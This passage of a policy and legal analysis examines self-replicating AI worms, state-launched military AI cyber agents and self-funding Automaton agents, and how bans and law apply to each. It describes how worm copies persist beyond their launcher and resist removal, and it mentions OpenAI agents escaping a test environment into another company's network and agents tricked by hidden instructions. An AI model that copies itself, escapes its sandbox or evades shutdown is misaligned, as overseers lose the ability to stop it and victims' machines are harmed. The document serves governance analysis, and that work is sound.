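Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also regard breaking in as the hard part. Their report for GovAI, which researches AI governance, covers worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. It considers AI that helps people write such worms, so its estimates do not cover worms that carry a model with them. They think most would-be attackers lack an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives the intruder extensive control and works without any action by the user. In April 2017 a group leaked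 elite exploits belonging to the US National Security Agency, and within two months the WannaCry and NotPetya worms had used them. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and think that worst-case versions could have done around $100 billion.

To estimate what AI might add, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) between July 2025 and January 2026. Only 17 to 21 people answered in each wave. Respondents had to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download the model. Under those assumptions, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such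 worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A separate risk model, which counts only the first major worm, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

These figures are rough orders of magnitude because the survey had so few respondents, as Halstead and Righetti acknowledge. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. They answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed a dramatic improvement in developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative.

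The Toronto worm suggests that attackers can work around the shortage of elite exploits. It spread through most of a network by exploiting many ordinary weaknesses, choosing a different one for each machine. It was much slower than WannaCry, which according to Guan and colleagues encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. But an attacker who only wants stolen computing power may not need a worm to spread quickly.

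### Why a deliberate launch is easier

An AI system that spreads on its own initiative must have copying itself as a goal, or arrive at it as a step towards some other goal. Air and colleagues point out that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A rogue system that runs on its developer's servers must also steal or recreate its own weights and then find hardware powerful enough to run them.

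A criminal faces neither problem, because he supplies the motive by typing an instruction and can download an open-weight model instead of stealing one. The software that connected the Qwen models to their tools is also free. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU for the smaller models costs $1 to $2 an hour, and he needs to rent only the first, since the worm steals the rest. He can also remove any training that makes the model refuse such orders. The worm that Guan, Nicolas Papernot and their colleagues built in Toronto likewise begins as a program on the attacker's own machine, so a human has launched it before it makes any decision.

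Criminals already have some of what they would need to launch AI worms. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of investigations at Anthropic into attackers who use AI. Chandrasekaran told AFP that humans using AI to improve their attacks are currently a bigger threat than AI systems going rogue, and that they are doing so "at scale". Criminals also have a supply of badly protected machines. Scripps News reported that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million, most of them cheap television boxes. Security expert Bruce Schneier told the outlet that hackers already break into household appliances to mine Bitcoin and steal login details.

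By mid-October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented an AI worm carrying its own model outside a laboratory. That month, Scripps News reported that Anthropic had not yet seen a full rogue replicator. Anthropic could have missed one, because a company that runs AI models mainly sees how people use its own models, and a worm built on another developer's open-weight model would never contact Anthropic's servers.

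### What the replication ban adds

If an approval-based ban limits conduct, the thief's worm does not breach it, because his instruction is the approval. The Palisade chain slightly strengthens his defence, because each new copy in it started with the original instruction, word for word. Even if negotiators required a separate approval for every copy, he could argue that his order travelled with the program and approved each one.

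If the ban limits design, it is hard to say who the developer is. One group released Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, and others wrote general-purpose software for using such models. Someone who combines the two and adds an instruction has a system that can replicate. If the ban applies to the model alone, releasing Qwen3.6-27B may have breached it, and so may releasing any other open-weight model of similar ability. If the ban applies to the finished combination, the developer is the thief, who has broken the ban as well as stealing the machines.

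Computer crime law already prohibits the criminal's launch, and so does the cyberattack line if the losses are serious. A ban on the copying itself would therefore rarely change whether the launch is legal.

### From the launch to the arrest

Premise 4 holds only if the law against launching a worm either deters the thief or lets somebody find him. In the second case, the copies must also stop once he is found.

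The history of computer worms gives some reason to doubt that the law deters people from launching them. Halstead and Righetti recount that individual hackers regularly launched worms from 1998 to 2005, infecting between thousands and tens of millions of systems, even though American courts had convicted Morris years earlier. Better security later made such attacks much harder, and states carried out the recent major ones. If difficulty deterred lone hackers more than fear of prison did, then AI that removes the difficulty will bring some of them back, and Halstead and Righetti expect that many would take the opportunity. This history isn't conclusive, because nobody can count the people who considered launching a worm and decided not to risk it.

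Their survey also asked about measures that work before anyone launches a worm. The median respondent thought that keeping a model on its developer's servers, with safeguards, would reduce the risk compared with letting anyone download it. Several added that this would mostly stop less skilled attackers and that capable ones would find ways round it.

Finding the launcher is harder when he uses stolen machines and an open-weight model. An attacker who uses a commercial AI service leaves an account and a record of his requests with the company, and one who rents servers leaves a payment record. The Toronto worm runs without a commercial AI service, and its launcher has nothing to pay for after the first machine. Investigators would have to trace the worm back from each victim's machine to the previous one. Tracing the three break-ins in the Palisade chain would have required records from three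 companies about machines in four countries. Investigators might find the launcher's instruction on every machine, which would be excellent evidence of his intent but might not reveal his name.

Prosecution takes time even in easy cases. Almost five months after Morris released his worm, prosecutors had not indicted him. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to spread slowly, taking days to double. If it doubled every three days and never ran out of targets, it would still grow from one device to two million, the size of Kimwolf, in about nine weeks. AFP reports that the researchers consider their estimate of the spread rough because it is based on one kind of device and one past network.

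### Copies that outlast the arrest

If the police arrest the thief, whether the worm stops depends on what it still needs from him. Hackers control an ordinary network of hijacked devices, such as Kimwolf, from outside, so investigators can halt it by taking over the means of control. A worm that sends its prompts to a commercial AI service fails when the company closes the account.

A worm that carries its own model has no such connection to cut. In the Palisade tests, copies that transferred successfully had everything they needed on the captured machine, and nobody had to send them further orders. The thief might have built in a stop command and might agree to reveal it, but a criminal has little reason to include one, since anyone who discovered it could shut down the worm. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which halted the attack after seven hours.

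The Toronto design is somewhat easier to weaken because its copies on small devices depend on captured GPU machines to run the model. Removing the worm from those machines would leave the other copies unable to act, at least until another GPU machine took over. The owners of the GPU machines might also notice the worm, since the machines are expensive and the model uses a lot of their capacity. Air and colleagues list heavy GPU use and large file transfers among the signs of a self-replicating agent, although both are routine at companies that work with AI. A worm that ran entirely on household devices would not have this weakness, but no one has shown that such a worm exists yet.

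Patching flaws is less effective against the Toronto worm than it was against earlier worms. When one flaw is patched, the worm can look for another, and it can learn of new ones from published advisories even while its launcher is in prison. Some devices can't be patched at all, and Schneier advises throwing away a flawed home router and buying a new one. Convicting the thief doesn't remove the copies either, so somebody must find and delete them on each machine, which may require legal powers to enter his victims' computers.

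By then nobody directs the copies any more, so the episode is a loss of control as well as misuse. The approval-based ban would still treat the copying as approved, because neither of its two main wordings provides for an approval to lapse when the person who gave it is in prison. The thief could perhaps withdraw the approval, and every later copy would then breach the ban, but the withdrawal would have no way of reaching the worm.

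## States that approve self-spreading cyber weapons

Unlike a thief, a government that launches a worm has nothing to fear from its own police, because they work for it. States appear to have launched both of the major worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. Neither contained any AI, but NotPetya is a good test of premise 3, the claim that misuse law forbids every seriously harmful launch. For NotPetya, several governments named the state responsible, and prosecutors charged individual officers.

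### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017. According to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, the worm arrived in an update to MeDoc, tax accounting software used by many Ukrainian businesses. It then spread with the help of EternalBlue, one of the leaked American exploits that WannaCry had used a month earlier. NotPetya was a destructive weapon that looked like extortion. It encrypted hard drives and demanded a ransom, but Halstead and Righetti note that victims could not decrypt the files.

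The launchers targeted Ukraine, with which Russia had been in armed conflict since 2014, but the worm spread to other countries. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, lists victims including the Danish shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, a port in Mumbai and Rosneft, Russia's biggest oil producer. Halstead and Righetti class the harm to Russian companies as an unforeseen side effect. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley hospital group lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week.

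The size of the outbreak is as uncertain as the Morris worm's. The usual figure of about 670,000 infected machines starts from one anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 in Ukraine, based on what he saw while helping several large companies. Halstead and Righetti combine that estimate with a security company's finding that Ukraine had 75 per cent of all infections. CCDCOE gives Ukraine's share as 80 per cent, which would lower the total to 625,000.

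The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The only academic estimate with a published method that Halstead and Righetti found comes from Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared those companies' customers with similar businesses and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. Some of that revenue probably went to competitors, which would make the loss to society smaller, but the estimate also leaves out all Ukrainian companies. A cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's claim gives only $2.6 billion. A figure near $10 billion is plausible but very rough.

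NotPetya was misuse, since the people who launched it meant to do harm. It also came close to a loss of control, because it damaged companies in the country that released it.

### Attribution, sanctions and an indictment

In February 2018, almost eight months after the launch, Britain and then the United States formally blamed Russia. The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised consequences, as Fortune (2018) reported. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the worm had infected Russian computers too. That was a poor argument, because worms can spread beyond their intended targets, but it shows how uncontrolled spread can help whoever launched a worm deny responsibility.

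Russia faced mostly financial and diplomatic consequences for NotPetya. The US Treasury cited the attack when it sanctioned Russian officials and agencies in March 2018. In July 2020 the European Union sanctioned the unit of Russian military intelligence (the GRU) that it held responsible.

In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment of six officers of Unit 74455 for NotPetya and other operations. The indictment accuses four of them of developing parts of the worm, which cost three victims alone nearly $1 billion. Each officer faces seven counts, including damaging protected computers and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. No court has tested these accusations. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, and in April 2022 the State Department was still offering up to $10 million for information about the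 six.

The launch was therefore illegal under American law, as Morris's was. The charges came more than three years after the worm did its damage, and the officers could be convicted only if they left Russia or Russia handed them over.

Stuxnet, an earlier worm, shows that a state can take more care over its target. An October 2026 news report republished by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva attributes it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and it was built to damage equipment only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. It still spread widely. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The designers limited the worm's damage much more successfully than its spread.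 A ban on self-replication concerns spread, so their care in limiting the damage would make no difference under it.

### From a fixed worm to a military agent

NotPetya could do only what its programmers had written. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. In their example, a state sponsor's only input is a one-line instruction to disrupt elections in another country. One part of the agent draws up a plan and directs the others, which research the electoral commission, find a way into its network and write the malware. The agent learns from stolen documents that the commission prints the voter rolls a week before polling day, so it wipes the servers and backups the day before printing.

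Dubber and Lazar expect states to build such agents for coercion and retaliation. A government could coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. It could retaliate through a "dead hand", a system that strikes back on its own if an enemy kills the leadership or cuts the country off from the internet. A dead hand would appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Competition would also tempt governments to deploy agents before testing them fully.

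They worry most about copying. An autonomous drone that goes wrong eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but an agent with copies on several continents does not. The agent might also split one model across many machines and store each part more than once, so that the remaining machines could replace whatever defenders removed. A loss of control could begin with a deliberate deployment or with the agent's escape from the laboratory developing it.

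The evidence for this threat model's assumptions varies. In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They thought existing AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the agent decides what to do with its access. In 2026, researchers in Toronto and at Palisade Research built worms that planned their own break-ins and copied whole models, but the targets were weakly defended and the worms had no military objective.

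The self-repairing network is further off. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow and unreliable connections would hamper a model spread over distant machines, but they call this an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. Anthropic's researchers spread a model across 15 television boxes and its output was very slow, which supports the concession. A military agent could use better hardware, but it would then have fewer machines to hide on.

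Sceptics might also expect defenders to notice an AI agent copying itself, since the weights of a capable model take up many gigabytes, while NotPetya was a few hundred kilobytes. Dubber and Lazar answer with four well-known breaches in which intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone reacted. To the objection that AI agents are too brittle to work unsupervised, they reply that network traffic is far easier for a machine to read than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage with no ability to adapt. The second reply proves less than they want, because if crude code can do that much harm, an AI agent mainly adds persistence, which nobody has yet demonstrated on real networks.

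Their proposed defences fall into three groups:

- Governments should keep the weapons from spreading to others. They should not hand them to proxy groups or leak an opponent's tools, and researchers should think twice before publishing the weights of models built for hacking.
- Defenders should develop systems that recognise unusual copying early, decoy machines that lure the agent into an isolated environment, and ways of feeding it corrupted data.
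- Operators of power and water systems should divide their networks into separate segments and keep manual controls and paper records.

These measures would be as useful against a worm launched by a thief as against one launched by a government ministry. They don't depend on catching or punishing the launcher, which makes sense when the launcher is a state.

### An official's order as approval

Suppose a defence minister signs an order for an AI agent to copy itself through another country's networks. If the ban limits conduct, the order counts as explicit human approval, so nothing the agent does under it breaches the ban.

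A court might refuse to accept the thief's approval because "authorization" implies a person entitled to give it. The minister, however, may well be entitled to give it under his own country's law. Rewording the ban to require that entitlement would remove the exemption for criminals but leave it in place for governments.

If the ban limits design, the ministry breaks it by building an agent without a lock on copying. The IDAIS scientists wanted developers to prove their compliance to national authorities, but here the developer and the authority are branches of the same government, and the developer can probably classify the evidence. Even a lock would change little, since the minister could open it.

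The ban does cover state launches in which the agent copies itself without explicit approval. Dubber and Lazar say that engineers might build copying into the agent, or that the agent might discover it as a useful step. In the election example, the sponsor asked for disruption and did not mention copies. If the agent then spreads on its own initiative, the state's agent has breached the ban. The ministry's lawyers could prevent this by adding a sentence to the next order that approves copying. That would be a small gain, because somebody would have to think about replication before the launch.

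A dead hand is a harder case because the officials would have approved the copying years in advance and might all be dead by the time it began. As with the thief in prison, the approval would still count, but here no living person could withdraw it.

The IDAIS line on cyberattacks has no approval exception, so it would cover an agent that caused damage like NotPetya's even if a minister had ordered the attack. The line would not clearly cover an agent that only spied, or one that stayed hidden until a war.

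### What other law forbids a government

Under the division-of-labour argument, misuse law deals with approved launches, but that law has its own exception for activity that governments approve. Section 1030(f) of Title 18, part of the American statute under which Morris was convicted, exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American agencies. In Britain, a minister can issue a warrant for the security services to interfere with computers if a judge approves it. A launch can therefore be lawful in the country that orders it even if it is a crime in every country it reaches.

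A state does not stand trial for a crime in another state's courts, and some of its officials are also immune. In the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002, the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is immune from criminal proceedings abroad, and the same protection covers heads of state and government. Lower officials can often claim immunity for acts they performed on behalf of the state, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers hacking. The United States charged the six GRU officers regardless. Foreign prosecutors can therefore charge the programmers, at least in theory, but not the minister who approved the launch while he holds office.

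The law of armed conflict applies to states directly and comes closest to forbidding self-spreading weapons regardless of who approves them. Article 51 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A worm that its launcher cannot confine to military targets seems to fit that description. Article 36 also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Russia is a party to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts that indiscriminate attacks are unlawful.

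The rule applies only in an armed conflict and covers only "attacks", meaning acts of violence. Lawyers disagree about whether wiping data, which is mostly what NotPetya did, counts as an attack if no equipment breaks. A government could also argue that an AI agent is more discriminating than an ordinary worm, because it can examine each machine and decide whether to damage it. Stuxnet gives this argument some support. The argument is weaker for an agent that nobody can recall, because the launcher cannot correct a mistake about its targets.

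In peacetime, more general rules apply. International law forbids a state to intervene coercively in another's internal affairs, and wiping another state's voter rolls before an election would be a strong example of a violation. It is much less clear whether spreading quietly through foreign computers is illegal. Some governments say that any such intrusion can violate sovereignty, while Britain has denied that such a specific rule exists.

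The United Nations has also agreed on norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. A group of government experts, including Russians and Americans, proposed eleven in 2015, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. One is that a state should not conduct activity contrary to its legal obligations that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its services to the public. Others are that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for unlawful cyber operations and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. The norms are voluntary, and NotPetya came about 18 months after the Assembly endorsed them. The word "intentionally" is also a problem, as it was in Morris's appeal, because Russia could say that it never intended to damage an American hospital.

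AI-specific laws mostly do not cover self-spreading weapons approved by states. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public or private bodies. The Act therefore does not cover a contractor that builds a self-spreading agent for an army. According to the Act's recitals, the exclusion ends if somebody uses the system for another purpose, so a criminal who obtained the agent could not rely on the exclusion.

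The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, makes two exceptions. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence altogether. Article 3(2) lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they are consistent with international law. The second exception at least refers to other rules, but they are the ones just described and have the same weaknesses.

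For states, premise 3 is only partly true. A launch like NotPetya's breaks the criminal law of the victims' countries and probably the law of armed conflict. But a government that releases a self-spreading agent in peacetime, to spy or to prepare for a later attack, may not break any clear international rule. The replication ban also exempts such a release, so the law itself leaves a misuse gap that better policing would not close.

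### A ban that no government can waive

States have accepted a stricter rule for biological weapons, which can also copy themselves. In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for delivering them in war. Article IV requires each party to prohibit these acts on its own territory. A minister's approval would not make an anthrax bomb lawful and would be evidence that the state had breached the convention.

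The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons without banning the handling of germs. A vaccine laboratory may keep dangerous bacteria because its purpose is peaceful, and nobody has to ask whether a human approved each culture. An equivalent rule for AI would let engineers copy a model between their company's servers but forbid any government to build an agent that spreads through other people's machines for hostile purposes. The drawback is that inspectors would have to judge purposes, which the approval-based ban avoids.

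The convention has no system of inspections, and its absolute ban did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. But the ban made that programme a violation from the first day, which Russia admitted in 1992. Under an approval-based ban, a state that approved a comparable cyber programme would not be breaking the rule at all.

### Whether states would give up the option

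Governments might refuse to sign such a rule. Dubber and Lazar think a ban on military cyber agents would fail. Cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and especially useful to weaker states. If a government showed inspectors the flaws its weapon exploits, the other side would fix them and the weapon would be useless. Software also leaks, as the American exploits behind NotPetya did, so criminals and rogue states would get the weapons anyway. They add that a ban might make defenders complacent.

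Some people with government experience already treat AI worms as tools. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency and later the first National Cyber Director, commented on Anthropic's research in the report that Formosa Deportiva republished. He considered it settled that AI worms are plausible and said that the better question is "how we will employ them, counter them", or combine them with other technologies. The report presents this as a suggestion about benevolent uses. A benevolent worm might enter vulnerable machines and repair them. Somebody tried this in 2003 with the Welchia worm, which removed another worm and installed Microsoft's patch, but its traffic clogged networks. Under the approval-based ban, a repair worm and a weapon would both be lawful once an official had approved them.

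The history of biological weapons weakens the case against a stricter rule. States renounced them even though they are also fairly cheap, deniable and hard to inspect for, partly because armies had little use for a weapon that could infect their own side. Worms can likewise damage the attacker and its allies. Halstead and Righetti list this among the main reasons for states not to release destructive worms, along with diplomatic retaliation and the fact that physical attacks are often more effective than cyberweapons. They suggest that Russia's own losses from NotPetya may partly explain why it has not repeated the attack.

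It is unclear how far this restrains governments. In the survey behind Halstead and Righetti's report, respondents estimated the chance that at least one of the most capable state teams would be willing to launch a data-damaging worm in a given year. The median superforecaster said 5 per cent and the median expert 35 per cent, but only four experts answered. Halstead and Righetti put it at 3 per cent and note that it could be higher in wartime. States can also have a financial motive. WannaCry was apparently a North Korean attempt to raise funds, though its payment system worked so badly that it brought in only about $250,000.

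A state that trusts an AI agent to spare friendly computers has less reason to fear damage to its own side, so it might be less reluctant to launch a self-spreading weapon. The agent could still hit those computers, and the government would find out only after the launch. States might give up destructive worms more readily than worms that quietly spy, since they largely tolerate each other's espionage.

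Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, the other leading AI power. The next exchange is due by November. As announced, neither arrangement limits what the two governments may launch. The channel could still help if one of them lost control of a self-spreading agent, because an early warning would give the other time to protect its networks. But the government giving the warning would have to admit that the agent was its own, which Russia has never done for NotPetya.

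## Self-funding agents released on rented servers

In case (c), the owner gives a program some money and tells it to rent its own servers. He doesn't break into any computers and has no government behind him. Since February 2026, anyone has been able to download Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source AI agent built for this purpose. Its creator, the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen, designed it to earn money, pay for its own computing and start copies of itself, with "no human operator required".

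### How Automaton pays, runs and copies

A person still has to start the first agent. The setup program creates a cryptocurrency wallet, and the person enters a name and a "genesis prompt", the agent's opening instruction. The agent then runs in a loop. A language model reads the agent's balance and history and chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result.

The agent pays through x402, a standard that lets a program pay for an online service while requesting it. The payments are in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value against the dollar. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that cards don't suit very small payments, because a fixed fee of 30 cents would take nearly all of a 31-cent payment.

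The project's hosting service, Conway Cloud, rents out servers and access to AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Customers need no account and face no identity check, according to *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026). An agent on Conway Cloud can therefore skip cloud companies' identity checks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed among the steps that models could not yet reliably complete.

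An agent that is short of money switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when its balance reaches zero. An agent that earns enough can rent another server, put money into a new wallet, write an opening instruction for the new agent and start it. Strictly speaking, this is not self-replication, because both agents send their prompts to models that run elsewhere and the first agent doesn't copy any model weights. But someone could connect the same software to an open-weight model and have the agent copy that too.

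Every agent has three built-in rules, which it passes on to its copies. The first forbids it to harm, deceive or steal from people or to break into other systems, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires it to support itself through honest work that others choose to pay for. The third forbids it to lie about what it is, but lets it keep its strategy secret from strangers. The agent can rewrite much of its code but not these rules. The launcher can change them because he has the code. He may also inspect every change the agent makes, but none of the rules requires it to stop when he tells it to.

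### How many agents ran and what they earned

According to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, the project's website claimed that the first automaton was already earning money. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were running. He also said that he was loading server credits for them $1,000 at a time, that the agents used these up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his credit cards. The agents he was paying for were therefore not funding themselves. Wen was vague about which strategies made money and compared successful agents to traders who keep their methods secret.

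MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, republished a claim that more than 18,000 agents had registered within days, without giving a source. Registering only adds an entry to a public list and doesn't require a working agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the type of registry that Automaton uses. By 13 May 2026 it held 50,985 agents from all projects on Base, the blockchain where automatons register. About 37 per cent had never linked to a file describing them, and only 15 per cent, or about 7,600, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The total is also doubtful, since Jin and colleagues counted only 40,591 agents on Base in August.

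Jin and colleagues also found that x402 payments on Base totaled $639,049 in the 30 days to early August 2026, shared among 84,314 sellers. The average of $7.58 each would pay for a very cheap server but hardly any use of a good model. Some sellers must have earned far more, and the total leaves out other income, such as trading profits. The figures don't separate out what Automaton's agents earned, but they give little reason to think that many covered their costs.

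Some people buy from such agents. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an essay from one. He got the idea when the philosopher Henry Shevlin posted an email from an agent "about 12 days old" that was looking for paid work to cover its running costs. Demand based on curiosity may fall as such emails become common.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected two days after Wen announced the project. In a post quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he called it wrong to lengthen "the feedback distance between humans and AIs". If nobody checks an agent's work for a month, a mistake can go uncorrected that long. Buterin thought the result for now would be "slop" that solves nobody's problems, but that the risk of an "irreversible anti-human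 outcome" would grow with more powerful AI. His worry about loss of control applies even if the person launching the agent means well.

Buterin also argued that the agents were not really sovereign, because they ran on models from centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*. OKX's unsigned post *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* adds that only the agent's own code is open, while Conway's closed servers handle hosting, model access and payment accounts. If so, Conway could stop most automatons by switching off those servers, which makes loss of control less of a worry for Automaton than for a successor that ran an open-weight model on several companies' servers.

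### Self-sovereign agents and rogue agents

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, gave this kind of system a definition a month after Automaton appeared. Roughly, a self-sovereign agent is an AI agent that pays for its own computing and keeps running without a human operator. They require four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent carries out tasks without human oversight in real time.
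- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing power to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its methods and tools when conditions change.

An automaton that runs on Wen's credits lacks resource autonomy, and one that depends on Conway's servers lacks persistence.

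Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but see several barriers. In tests, AI agents have earned more than they cost on single tasks, but a self-sovereign agent would have to do so continuously in a changing market. Online platforms use identity checks and other measures to keep out automated accounts. Criminals can trick an agent into sending them its money, for example by hiding instructions in text it reads. An agent that keeps revising its methods may also spoil one that worked. Better models should help with most of these problems, but platforms can respond by checking customers more strictly.

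Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and into the network of the AI company Hugging Face without human approval. Ball calls them rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut them down. A self-sovereign agent, by contrast, might sell translations, obey the law and never go rogue. Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and expects at least some to be rogue.

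Ball also reports meeting people, "some of them quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents on purpose. He attributes this either to a taste for performance art or to a fanatical belief that computation can never be unsafe. His account is unverified: he names nobody and doesn't say how many people told him this, and people don't always do what they announce. But the idea isn't far-fetched, since Wen had already published software for making such agents. Qu and colleagues also expected some developers to release agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments.

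### When a population of copies grows

A small profit margin may determine how far such a release spreads. Suppose each copy earns 12 dollars a day and spends 10 on computing, so it saves 2 dollars a day. Setting up another copy costs 100 dollars, including 30 for the new copy's wallet, so each copy can pay for another about every 50 days. Starting from one agent, the population doubles about every 50 days, reaching 128 copies after 350 days and 16,384 after 700.

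If earnings fall to 9 dollars a day, each copy loses a dollar a day. A copy with 30 dollars in its wallet stops after 30 days, and the population dies out without anyone intervening.

| Earnings per copy per day | Left over after costs of $10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | –$1 | the population dies out |
| $10 | $0 | copies survive but do not multiply |
| $11 | $1 | doubles every 100 days |
| $12 | $2 | doubles every 50 days |
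| $14 | $4 | doubles every 25 days |

The number of copies would grow faster if they pooled their savings, because no money would sit idle while each copy saved up 100 dollars. If each copy earned 12 dollars, a large population would then grow by 2 per cent a day and double about every 35 days.

Qu and colleagues state two general conditions for lasting growth. Expected revenue must at least equal operating costs (E[R] ≥ C), which include the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The agents must also start new copies faster than anyone removes them. In the example, hosting companies could hold the population steady by deleting half the copies every 50 days.

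It is unclear whether real agents could earn such a margin. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim that agents can run on the MiniMax-M2.5 model for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day. They also cite a LinkedIn post whose author said that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or nearly $29 a day. At those rates, an agent would make a profit of almost $5 a day. But both claims come from people promoting their own work, and one good week doesn't show that an agent could keep this up for a year.

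Growth also tends to reduce the margin, because the copies compete with one another. Ball expects agents to bid down the price of online gig work until it pays only for subsistence. If earnings in the example fell from 12 dollars to 10, the population would stop growing. An agent that then found more profitable work, which could be crime, would have an advantage. Ball guesses that many self-sovereign agents will commit or facilitate crimes. Qu and colleagues warn that even an agent with a harmless purpose may drift into spam or phishing if those pay better.

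### What the ban and computer crime law leave out

A launcher who writes "make copies whenever you can afford them" in the opening instruction has explicitly approved the copying, so a ban that limits conduct does not forbid his launch. If a user writes only "sell translations", any copies breach the ban because he has not explicitly approved them, even if he knows from the documentation that successful automatons copy themselves.

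It is harder to argue that the launcher approved the copies made by later generations of agents. In the Palisade chain, each copy received the human's instruction word for word, but an automaton writes a new instruction for each agent it starts. An agent three generations after the first may therefore follow an instruction that no human has read.

On the design reading, Automaton looks like a clear breach, since Conway Research advertises that it can copy itself without a human. Conway's lawyers could argue that Automaton is not an AI system because it contains no model weights. If that argument failed, there would be little doubt that Conway was the developer, because it built in the copying.

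The main computer crime offences do not apply, because the server owners give the agents access in return for payment. Breaking a hosting company's terms probably doesn't change this in the United States. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer searched an official database in return for a bribe. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Court left open whether limits in a contract could ever count as limits on access.

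### Contracts, money laundering and sanctions

A hosting company whose terms forbid self-copying agents can close an agent's account, but the agent can then look for another host. The company has little reason to sue a customer who has paid. Companies such as Conway Cloud want agents as customers, so their terms are unlikely to forbid them. The launcher may still be responsible for the rental bills. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no human reviews their actions. An agent that gives a false name to pass an identity check may expose its launcher to a fraud charge, but prosecutors would have to prove that the launcher intended the deception.

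Money-laundering law concerns the proceeds of crime, so an agent that sells translations and spends the income on servers is not laundering money, even if its wallet hides the owner. The law becomes relevant if the copies earn money by fraud and the launcher knowingly takes a share. Money-laundering law also requires banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to check their customers, but an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them directly on servers may never need either.

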